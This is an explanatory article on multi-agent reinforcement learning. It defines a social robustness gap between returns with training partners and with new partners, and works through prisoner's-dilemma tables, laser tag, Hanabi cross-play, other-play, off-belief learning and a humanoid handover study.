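# Social robustness in learned multi-agent policies: why high training returns can fail when partners, roles or norms change

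## What the social robustness gap is and how to compute it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each agent observes some of that world, acts, and receives a number called the reward. It chooses its actions using a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps everything the agent has observed so far to its next action. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one run of the game, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode. The per-capita return is the mean of the returns over a group.

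The social robustness gap is the return agents earn in their training population minus the return they earn with different co-players on the same task. The training population is the group of agents that learned together and so shaped one another's policies. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself or with other agents that are learning at the same time. Self-play needs no human data and can generate as many games as needed, but the training score measures only how well members of one population do with one another. It does not show how the same agents would do with anyone else.

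Some of these games are fully cooperative: all players receive the same reward, and their only problem is coordinating. Others are social dilemmas, which Peysakhovich and Lerer (2018), in *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas*, describe as a tension between individual interest and the interests of others. Each player gains by defecting (taking the selfish option), but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

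In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other player does. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that when the same two players meet repeatedly, each must weigh the immediate gain from defecting against later retaliation. This allows for reciprocity rules, which are policies that make cooperation depend on how others have behaved. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

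### Why training leaves some behaviour uncorrected

For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment, because their actions change what it sees and what its own actions earn. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) based the test suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* on this fact. They point out that a policy that worked well against its old co-players can become useless against new ones, even though the map and the physics are the same.

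Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy on the histories that occur during training, and in self-play the population produces those histories itself. Take two players who always cooperate, and another two who play tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma both pairs produce the same record, mutual cooperation from start to finish, and everyone earns 30. The two policies differ only in what they do after a defection, and nobody defects. More training of this kind would never pull them apart, because they earn the same reward on every history that either pair produces. (Real learners do try random actions, especially early on, so a few defections will turn up. But those come from beginners, and they grow rarer as the population settles. What a policy picked up from them is a poor guide to a partner who defects on purpose.)

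Something similar happens in cooperative games with conventions, which are ways of coordinating that work only if everyone follows them. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right. One training run may settle on left and another on right. Either habit works perfectly with partners from the same run, so the robots have no reason to learn that the other direction works too. In cross-play, a test that pairs robots from separate runs, they crash half the time.

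*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes such agents as "overfit to one another's behavior". *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) explains more specifically that the agent acts on what it expects its partners to do and stops reacting to what they are doing. This doesn't lower returns in training, because the expectation is always right there.

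The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of simulated battles that researchers use to compare cooperative learning methods. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) recall an earlier finding that in many of these battles, a policy that observes only the time step, and no allies or enemies, still wins at a non-trivial rate. They conclude that return does not distinguish between competent solo play, conventions an agent shares with itself, and real reliance on a teammate.

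Language models that learn from game outcomes run the same risk. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a model could memorise the conventions of its training games or learn to exploit the habits of one fixed opponent. It therefore tests its models on both unseen opponents and held-out games.

Policies trained by self-play can do well against strangers. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) notes that self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, although no theory guaranteed that they would. To explain this, the paper examines how closely a multiplayer game can be broken down into two-player zero-sum games. A coordination game is the opposite extreme. If two players earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, a player who learned action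 *a* in one training run and a player who learned action *b* in another will earn 0 together in every round.

### The gap and the regret

To compute the gap one needs a population, some new company, and a rule about whose rewards to count. Leibo and colleagues supply the vocabulary. The focal population consists of the agents under test, the background population consists of held-out agents whom they have never met, and the score is the mean return of the focal players alone. Write *f* for the agents under test and *g* for the new company. Then

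gap = R(*f*) − R(*f* with *g*)

where R(*f*) is the per-capita return when members of *f* fill every seat, and R(*f* with *g*) is the mean return of the focal players when members of *g* fill the other seats.

A second measure ignores the training population altogether. The best response to some company is the policy that earns the most in it. Regret against the best response is what that policy would earn minus what the tested policy does earn:

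regret = R(best with *g*) − R(*f* with *g*)

Subtract one line from the other and a useful identity drops out:

gap = [R(*f*) − R(best with *g*)] + regret

The bracketed term compares the returns the agents earned in training with the highest return any policy could achieve with the new partners, so the tested policy's behavior with those partners does not affect it.

The table illustrates the difference with the ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each row has one focal player, and "best possible" is the return of a player who knows in advance how the partner plays.

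| Policy under test | New partner | With its own kind | With the new partner | Best possible | Gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 30 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 30 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 1 |
| Always defect | Tit-for-tat | 10 | 14 | 32 | −4 | 18 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Always defect | Always cooperate | 10 | 50 | 50 | −40 | 0 |

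Against a partner who always defects, the constant cooperator's score drops from 30 to 0 and tit-for-tat's from 30 to 9, so their gaps are 30 and 21. These gaps understate how much better tit-for-tat handles this partner, because no policy can score more than 10 against it, which makes 20 points of each loss unavoidable. Tit-for-tat lost only one point beyond that, by cooperating in the opening round before it had seen the partner move, while the constant cooperator lost ten.

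The reverse case is a bigger problem for the gap as a measure. Two constant defectors earn 10 each. If one of them is paired with a tit-for-tat partner instead, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The gap is minus 4, which counts as better than fully robust. Yet the defector could have earned 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. It missed more than half of that total. The gap doesn't show this shortfall because it compares the 14 only with the defector's score with its original partner, which was so low that almost any change would have improved it.

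The raw gap reflects both how difficult the partners are and how weak the policy is, and these two effects cannot be separated using the gap alone. Single-agent research ran into this problem earlier. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a test set may be easier or harder than the training set, so a gap of zero does not imply perfect generalisation. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports methods with small gaps but poor test scores, because their agents also did badly in training. A gap is therefore nearly useless without the two returns used to compute it.

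Regret is better at isolating the policy's own failing, but one problem is that zero regret with every partner is usually impossible. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025), which calls the quantity cooperative regret and trains agents to minimise it, gives a one-step example. Two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if the objects differ. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, so no policy can do as well as possible with both. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, a player who might be facing either tit-for-tat or a constant defector must choose an opening move without knowing which. Cooperating loses a point against the defector, while defecting loses a point against tit-for-tat, even if the player cooperates from the second round on. Tit-for-tat incurs its single point of regret against the defector because it can't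 know its partner in advance, and it would be harsh to call that a failing.

The table's last two rows show a more serious problem, at least in social dilemmas. Tit-for-tat with a constant cooperator earns 30, the same as at home, and both players do well. Yet its regret is 20, because it could have exploited its partner in every round. The constant defector does exploit its partner in every round, leaving it with nothing, and gets the best possible regret score, zero. Regret measures only how well an agent pursues its own interest. This does no harm in a game with a shared reward, since whatever is best for the tested agent is also best for its teammates. Where interests conflict, the evaluation also has to include the other players' returns. Leibo and colleagues propose the background population's per-capita return as a secondary measure for this purpose.

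Finally, the best response is rarely known. Researchers can work it out by hand for a ten-round matrix game, but in a game where agents move around a map they have to train it, and a poorly trained approximation makes the regret look smaller than it is. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) train an approximate best response for each evaluation partner and report how close the tested agent comes to it, as a ratio called Best Response Proximity. They criticize mean returns for ignoring how capable the evaluation partners are, a problem the table also illustrates.

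### Related quantities under other names

"Social robustness gap" is a descriptive label with no standard definition. Van der Heiden and colleagues come closest in wording, defining robustness as an agent's ability to deal with changes in the other agents' behaviour, but they don't define a gap. Many papers subtract one return from another, but they differ in which return they subtract from which, so it helps to check this before comparing their numbers.

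Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report a column headed "Gap", the absolute difference between self-play and cross-play return. One of their tasks puts four agents on a five-by-five grid with four goals, and the agents must end up on different ones. Standard self-play earns 990.0 with its own kind and 77.4 with agents from other training runs, a gap of 912.6. There are 24 ways to share out four goals among four agents, and each run settles on its own. The method that Kang and colleagues propose brings the gap down to 24.8, mostly by raising the cross-play return to 957.2, which is the right way to do it. (Because they take the absolute value, the constant defector's minus 4 would come out as plus 4. In a fully cooperative game that seldom matters.)

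Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compare the return agents earn with their original team to the return they earn with ten held-out partners. In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must deliver soup together, agents trained with a common multi-agent algorithm earned 18.49 in self-play and 2.99 with the held-out partners. Luo and Li also compare each policy's return with the held-out partners before and after training. In Overcooked, that return was 9.81 points lower after training.

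A pair's training return can rise even when the agent under study has not improved. Luo and Li also check for this by saving both agents before and after training and playing all four combinations: both untrained, both trained, and each trained agent with the other's untrained version. In a short navigation task, the pair's joint return rose by 1.066 over training. But when paired with the untrained partner, the trained version of the agent under study did 0.119 worse than its untrained version. All of the improvement came from the partner and from the fit between the two agents.

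The baseline can also differ between papers in ways that are easy to miss. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) has columns for a "matched pool", for "held out" partners and for the "change" between them. Both groups of partners are new to the agent, but the matched ones come from the same training procedure as the partners it learned with. The change therefore captures the effect of a new type of partner and leaves out any drop in performance from meeting a new individual of a familiar type, so it may well be smaller than the raw gap as defined here. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), the baseline is a language model's accuracy when it answers questions alone, and "robustness" is the relative change in accuracy once it receives peers' signals.

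Other comparisons measure something closer to regret than to the gap. *Options as responses* (2019) tested self-play agents against held-out opponents in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players gather their weapons from a map, and compared them with agents trained specifically to exploit those opponents. The best self-play agents won most of the confrontations that the specialists won, but by small margins, so they earned only part of the specialists' return. The size of the regret therefore depends on whether it is measured in wins or in return.

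The Nash gap is a related measure from game theory. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) defines it as the sum, over all players, of what each could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies, so it measures regret with the players' current partners. Two tit-for-tat players have a Nash gap of 4 in the ten-round game, since each could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round.

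### Partners, roles and rules of reciprocity

A policy's social setting can change in several ways, and each harms performance differently. The simplest change is to replace the policy's partners while keeping the game and the roles the same. The swerving robots are an example. Their interests don't conflict, and the new partners may be as skilled as the old ones, but they follow different conventions.

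A change of roles puts the tested agents themselves in different positions. A role is a player's position in a game, and Agapiou and colleagues define it as fixing what the player can observe and which actions it can take. Roles can also form without a rule that prescribes them. In one Melting Pot game, players are rewarded only for berries, which grow only if players keep a river clean. Suppose a population has split into cleaners and pickers and earns a good return. If the players of a test episode are drawn at random from that population, they may all be pickers. The river then gets dirty, the berries stop growing and everyone's return falls, even though each player is doing what it did in training. The Melting Pot protocol draws its focal players independently so that no training method can rely on a fixed division of labour.

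The rule of reciprocity can also change. A partner can be competent, hold its usual role and be disposed to cooperate, yet respond differently to defection. Tit-for-tat defects once in response to a single defection and then cooperates again, while a harsher rule, often called grim trigger, cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. A player who has learned to defect in the first round and cooperate from then on scores 29 over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, but only 5 against grim trigger. The highest possible score against either is 32, reached by the same sequence of moves, so the whole 24-point drop is regret rather than the result of a harder partner.

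*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* studies a related problem in bargaining, where players may all be willing to cooperate but hold different norms about what outcome is fair. In this setting, policies that cannot adapt to another norm do badly with one another. Adaptable policies do better, but the more readily an agent accepts other norms, the easier it is to exploit.

In each of these cases, the remedy involves behaving differently with different partners, although "robust" usually means steady. The policy that always cooperates is as steady as a policy can be, yet it has the largest gap in the table. *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents* (2026) makes the same point about language models that play roles in social simulations. Ideally, such an agent ignores a mere rewording of its situation but responds to a real change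 in it, which the paper calls selective robustness.

### Other kinds of robustness

The social robustness gap concerns changes in the players while the game stays fixed. Most research on generalisation in reinforcement learning instead concerns physical changes, such as new mazes, heavier limbs or slippery floors. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), for example, tests simulated walking and hopping bodies under altered dynamics. Some multi-agent research also changes the game. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* optimises worst-case performance in games whose dynamics may shift within a prescribed range. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) keeps the same 30 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and changes the rules of play in 20 ways.

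Success at one of these is not evidence of success at the other. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows this clearly in a task where two agents on a grid earn a reward when they reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with the goals always in the same places failed when the goals moved. Those trained by self-play with the goals in many places coped with new locations but did worse with a new partner, because they had settled on their own conventions. When both the partner and the locations were new, these agents earned about half as much as agents trained with varied partners and varied locations.

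Adversarial robustness concerns how a policy performs in the worst case. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) generates scenarios to expose the weak points of trained policies. This is valuable if one expects attackers, but most unfamiliar partners don't intend harm, and preparing an agent for the worst case can make it perform worse with them. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, always defecting has the best guaranteed return, at least 10 points with any partner, but it earned 14 of a possible 32 points with a partner who was ready to cooperate.

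Zero-shot coordination is much closer. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no training with its new partners before the test, whereas transfer learning and meta-learning typically allow several practice episodes, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. The agent may still react within the episode, which a policy like tit-for-tat depends on. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem for cooperative games as building agents that coordinate with partners they have never seen. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) explains that in the strict form of the problem, the new partners have also learned to coordinate with newcomers, and that methods that succeed with such partners fail with partners who use a specialised convention.

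All players in zero-shot coordination share one reward, so none can gain by defecting. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects that this removes the tension that makes cooperation a problem, and that "cooperation is only interesting when defection pays". That is too strong as a judgment on coordination research, since the colliding robots have a real problem, but it correctly identifies how zero-shot coordination differs from social dilemmas and bargaining. The gap as defined here covers those settings, where new partners may have different goals.

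Ad hoc teamwork drops the assumption that the strangers come from a similar training process. The agent must work with whatever teammates it gets, provided only that they are competent. *ROTATE* (Wang and colleagues) defines a competent teammate as one that reaches at least a set return when paired with its best response. This condition excludes partners with whom nobody could do well, and so removes much of the difficulty that inflates a raw gap. A constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma would fail it at any threshold above 10. But ad hoc teamwork, too, gives the whole team a common reward, and outside such teams an agent cannot choose to meet only partners worth cooperating with.

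## Separately trained copies as partners: laser tag and Hanabi

Cross-play is the mildest change of partner, since the new partner is equally practised and comes from another run of the same training program. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured its effect in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. They then had the first player from every run play 100 episodes with the second player from every run, and recorded each pair's mean total reward in a grid called the joint-policy correlation matrix. Rows show which run produced the first player and columns show which run produced the second, so only the pairs on the diagonal trained together.

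Write *D* for the mean of the diagonal cells and *O* for the mean of the rest. The proportional loss is

loss = (*D* − *O*) / *D*

This is the gap as a share of the training return, so one can compare games with different scoring.

The grid also corrects a flaw in the raw gap. Every policy appears both on and off the diagonal, so the strangers are on average exactly as capable as the familiar partners. If the players share one reward, the best response to a stranger earns at least what the stranger's own training partner earned, because that partner's policy is one of the possible responses. The average regret with strangers is therefore at least *D* − *O*, so difficult partners cannot explain a large cross-play loss in a cooperative game. A small loss is much less informative, for reasons shown by the robot study at the end of this section.

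In the laser-tag game that Lanctot and colleagues used, two agents move around a map for 1,000 steps. Each sees 17 spaces ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and can fire a beam of light. An agent hit twice returns to a starting position, and the shooter gets a point. The table gives mean total reward per episode, first for agents that learned independently and then for agents trained with the paper's proposed remedy.

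| Game and map | Independent: own partner | Independent: stranger | Loss | Remedy: own partner | Remedy: stranger | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 6% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
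| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | −1.5% |

(For small3 the paper prints losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't follow from its own means. The table uses the means.)

On the small4 laser tag map, two agents trained together score about 20 points combined, while two trained separately score fewer than 6. The loss grows on larger maps, where agents see a smaller part of the map. This is probably because an agent that can't see the other has to guess where it will be, based on what it learned in training. The players in laser tag are rivals, so the argument about shared rewards doesn't apply. Separately trained agents each earn less, but we can't tell from the combined score whether they are worse at shooting or better at staying out of the way.

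In the gathering game the agents collect apples, and in pathfind both get a point once both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games show almost no loss because they need no coordination. Pathfind is the more informative example because its players depend on each other for the reward, yet each can reach its own destination without watching the other, so the pair has no reason to develop private habits.

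The remedy starts from a policy that acts at random. The algorithm then trains a new policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of the policies so far, adds it to the collection, works out a new mixture and repeats. Every policy keeps some minimum weight in the mixture so that later ones can still deal with earlier ones. Training the policies one after another is slow, so the experiments used a parallel version, Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, with ten levels that train at the same time against mixtures from their own and lower levels. On small4 this cut the loss from 72% to 15%. The loss was 15.6% with five levels and 24.6% with three.

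Most of the improvement comes from separately trained agents earning more together. On small4, their return rose from 5.71 to 15.90. But the agents usually earned less with the partners they had trained with. In pathfind, that return fell from 108.73 to 90.15, even though playing with separately trained partners had hardly reduced returns there in the first place.

### Hanabi and its private signals

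Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, has become the usual test for this problem. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's hand but not their own. Players try to lay out each colour in order from 1 to 5, scoring one point per card, for a maximum of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. Discarding a card recovers a token. The game ends when a third card is played wrongly.

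Because hints are limited to eight, good players make each one convey more than its literal content. If both know that a hint of "green" is given only for a card that can be played now, then "green" also means "play it". *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a research benchmark, notes that people do well at it even without agreeing on conventions beforehand.

Learning agents find such conventions by themselves, and different training runs find different ones. In their 2020 paper on zero-shot coordination, Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading self-play method for Hanabi. The agents scored 23.97 on average with their own partners but only 2.52 when paired with another of the twelve. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took this as an instruction to play the second,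 and three such mistakes end the game.

The twelve agents came from four network designs with three seeds each, so the test varied the design as well as the seed. The drop proves that conventions exist, but Fukushima and Puphal (2026) point out in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* that it doesn't show what the conventions were or where in the game the players used them. They instead compute the exact probability that a play will fail, given the hints a player has received and the cards in view. Players who fail less often than this must be getting information elsewhere, and the margin measures how much their conventions add. They find that conventions matter most in the middle of the game.

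### The lever game and other-play

Hu and colleagues use a much smaller game to explain the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, once, without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, the best possible training score. A second run also earns 1, but it chooses its lever independently of the first. Agents from the two runs therefore match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the inferior lever, which is the only one a stranger can pick out from the payoffs. Self-play never chooses that lever because it is always worse in training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a game with the same pattern, in which two equivalent conventions pay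 10 and a safe move that needs no convention pays 8.

The 2020 paper's solution, other-play, changes the score that training maximises. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that changes nothing of consequence. One can swap any of the nine full-price levers with one another, for instance, but not with the tenth. Self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected return J(π₁, π₂). Other-play looks for the pair with the highest

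E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels changed accordingly. Suppose both players have learned to pull lever 3. A random relabelling sends the partner to any of the nine with equal probability, so the pair is now worth 1/9. If both have learned to pull the tenth lever, the relabelling leaves the partner where it was, and the pair is worth 0.9. Training on this score therefore picks the tenth lever in every run. Hu and colleagues also prove that if one designer uses other-play, a designer working separately can do no better than use it too.

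*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 5! = 120 symmetries in Hanabi, one for each way of recolouring the cards. At the start of each training game, each agent draws its own recolouring at random, then sees and acts through it throughout the game. When one agent hints blue, the other may see a hint of red. A private code in which blue means "discard" and red means "play" therefore fails during training, when the learning algorithm can correct it.

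Other-play raised the mean cross-play score of the twelve agents from 2.52 to 15.32. A simpler method, training the agents to also predict whether each of their cards was playable, raised it slightly more, to 17.65, perhaps because the extra task rewards attention to what the hints literally reveal. Combining the two methods raised it to 22.07, and self-play scores hardly changed.

Shuffling the colours can't remove every arbitrary code. The worst partner among the other-play agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That code treats all colours alike, so recolouring doesn't change it, and a stranger still can't guess it. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries. A person can write one for a card game, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, stress that finding symmetries is computationally hard in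 general.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses arbitrary codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's actions. The method needs no list of symmetries. It uses a fixed policy, π₀, usually one that acts at random, and a policy in training, π₁. At each step, the learner assumes that all players have followed π₀ so far and will follow π₁ from then on.

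The first assumption strips past actions of any hidden meaning. A random player hints green as readily when the card is useless as when it is playable, so all the learner can conclude from the hint is that the card is green. The second assumption keeps the future sensible, because the learner can count on a partner who will make good use of the facts it receives. Formally, the value of a situation in which a player has observed the history *h* is

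V(*h*) = E[ V^π₁(*s*) ], with *s* drawn from the states that are likely given *h* if π₀ chose all past actions.

In Hanabi, the training program first fits a model to predict a player's own hand under this assumption. To evaluate a move, the program samples a hand from the model, plays the move in a simulated game with that hand, simulates the partner's reply using the current π₁, and uses the resulting reward as the learning target.

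In a toy game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice can turn a light bulb on or off, remove a screen so that Bob sees the pet, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game for 1 point. Bob wins the pair 10 points if he guesses right and loses them 10 if he guesses wrong. He can also end the game for 0.5 points. In self-play, they learn to use the bulb as a code and score 10. Half the runs learn that "on" means dog and half that it means cat, so partners from different runs gain or lose 10 points depending on whether they learned the same code.

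In off-belief learning, Bob assumes that the bulb was set at random, so it gives him no information about the pet. A guess would score 0 on average, so he does better to stop for 0.5. Alice expects this. If she removes the screen, Bob will see the pet and guess right, which scores 10 − 5 = 5, more than her other options would. Ten independent runs all learned to remove the screen, which gives up 5 of the 10 points that a shared code could earn. An agent trained only to do its best with a random partner would end the game at once, because it would expect Bob to guess at random even when he could see the pet.

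Once trained, π₁ can take the place of π₀ for another round of training. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been playing sensibly, so it can infer, for example, that a partner who passes over an apparently good move knows something against it. In theory every level has a single solution (given a fixed amount of randomness in the policy), so separate runs should agree at each level. The 2021 paper reports these average scores for two-player Hanabi:

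| Training method | Own partner | Another run | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Rank Bot, one of the other-play agents, signals mainly with ranks. Color Bot got extra reward early in training for hinting colours. Clone Bot imitates records of human games.

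Level-1 off-belief learning agents score almost 21 with no conventions at all, and level 4 nearly closes the cross-play gap at a score of about 24. Other-play agents score 21.77 with one another but 4.05 with Color Bot. The level-4 agent scores 21.78 with Color Bot, so other-play's regret there is at least 17.7 points. Separate other-play runs cooperate well partly because they consistently settle on rank signals. The level-4 agent is weaker with Rank Bot, scoring 14.46, while an other-play agent scores 22.81.

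So each method replaces the assumption that the partner is the one from training with a different, fairly strong assumption. Other-play assumes that the stranger also avoids breaking symmetries. Level 1 of off-belief learning assumes that a stranger's past moves reveal no intention, so it discards much of the information in a competent stranger's moves. Higher levels assume that the partner reasons to a particular depth.

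Off-belief learning also has trouble when players move at the same time. In a one-step game it is identical to self-play, as the 2021 paper acknowledges, so it would fail the lever game. The paper suggests putting the moves in an artificial order, but that wouldn't help here. The second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, value each of the nine full-reward levers at 0.1 and the tenth at 0.09, and choose among the nine. The first player would expect this and do the same, so their average score would again be 0.11. Errors also arise in practice. In the toy game, the runs began to diverge at higher levels, although in theory they have only one solution. *Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) traces one source of error to the model that predicts the hidden cards, which has to work in situations unlike those it was trained on.

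### One try or several

These difficulties raise the question of whether zero-shot tests ask for something reasonable. Suppose all ten levers paid 1. No training method could then earn more than 0.1 in a single try with a stranger, so a low score would say nothing about skill. But give the same two players a hundred tries. If both pull levers at random until they match and then stay with the lever that worked, they will match after ten tries on average and never miss again. (They have to share that rule as well, though it is a much easier thing to expect of a stranger than lever 3.)

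Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, make this case for Hanabi. They argue that no single policy may be able to play well with every competent partner at first sight, and that a useful agent should improve with a new partner as they play. They propose to measure what the agent loses while it learns. For agent *i* and partner *j* over *T* episodes, the adaptation regret is

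R = *T* · C*ⱼ − (C¹ + C² + … + Cᵀ)

in expectation, where Cᵗ is the score of the pair in episode *t* and C*ⱼ is the best score possible with that partner. This is the regret against the best response, added up over the learning period. In practice they set C*ⱼ to 25, the highest score in the game, so a partner with whom nobody could get 25 inflates the figure.

They paired each trained agent with five fixed partners from various algorithms and let it keep learning. Off-belief agents did well with other off-belief agents but poorly with agents trained by plain self-play. Every method needed millions of episodes to adapt. Independent Q-learning, a basic method in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment, at first adapted to the most diverse partners faster than off-belief learning, though off-belief agents ended with higher scores. Adding other-play to a basic method made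 adaptation worse.

This is discouraging for these particular agents, but it is weaker evidence against few-shot coordination as a goal, because none of them had a mechanism for learning a partner's habits quickly. They all adapted through slow changes to the network's weights. *CooT* (2025) instead has the agent adapt in context, by conditioning on recent play while its weights stay fixed. Hu and colleagues had pointed toward this approach at the end of the 2021 paper, where they remark that people adapt to each other and introduce conventions within a single game.

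Few-shot testing seems fairer when the same partners will meet again and an early mistake does little harm, as in card games. It is less suitable when the first attempt matters. A total over many episodes can also hide a very bad start, so Nekoei and colleagues recommend looking at the scores at several points along the way.

Mirakhor's (2026) Carnegie Mellon thesis, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, presents BEACON, a method that learns from recorded games and then adapts during play. It groups the records by convention and trains a specialist for each group. During play, it adapts by simulating how hands might continue under its current beliefs. On Hanabi with two and three players, Mirakhor reports state-of-the-art zero-shot coordination with up to five times fewer training frames than strong methods that learn by playing. With human partners, BEACON only matched a leading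 method of that kind, so its clearest advantage is that it needs less training.

### When separate runs share the same habit

Cross-play between seeds takes little extra work, but it may not be a hard enough test, because seeds of one program differ only by chance, while designers who work separately would write different programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They built 22 versions of the training program with different technical details, trained eight seeds of each and kept the 11 versions whose agents were competent in self-play. Agents from different seeds scored 4.89 together when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions. This suggests that differences in code add little difficulty, at least for this algorithm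 in this game, though all the versions trained on the same objective.

Cross-play can't detect a habit that the objective itself encourages, because the habit will turn up in every run. In the preprint *When Will You Hand It Over?* (November 2026), Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues found a clear case in a simulated humanoid robot that learns to take a parcel from somebody's hand. The giver is a second learned policy that controls how fast the hand reaches out and when it lets go, within speed and acceleration limits meant to match a human's. The two policies trained together and largely shared a reward. A handover counts as a success only if the robot ends up holding the half-kilogram parcel alone for half a second, the parcel never drops or slips more than 3 centimetres, and the robot never presses on the giver's hand with more than 20 newtons.

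Khoshnazar and colleagues trained two giver-receiver pairs from different seeds and tested each receiver in 200 scenarios per partner. One receiver succeeded in 95.0% of handovers with its own partner and 96.0% with the partner from the other seed. The other succeeded in 89.5% and 79.5%. By the usual standard of cross-play, these policies are robust. But both receivers succeeded in only 30.5% of handovers with scripted givers, which vary in when they start, how fast they reach and whether they hesitate. Cross-play had overstated the receivers' success with these givers by factors of 3.1 and 2.6.

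The cause was mostly when the giver started moving. Delay reduces reward, so the learned giver always started immediately in both runs, and each receiver learned to reach out at once and take the parcel in mid-movement. When the researchers delayed the receiver's familiar partner by one second and changed nothing else, success fell from 95.0% to 6.0% for the first seed and from 87.0% to 33.5% for the second (87.0% is a repeat measurement of the 89.5%). With the delay, the receiver met the parcel 30 centimetres from the expected place instead of 9, and its hand was already partly closed. Conversely, scripted givers that started early and moved fast and smoothly raised success from 30.5% to 80.0% and 65.0%.

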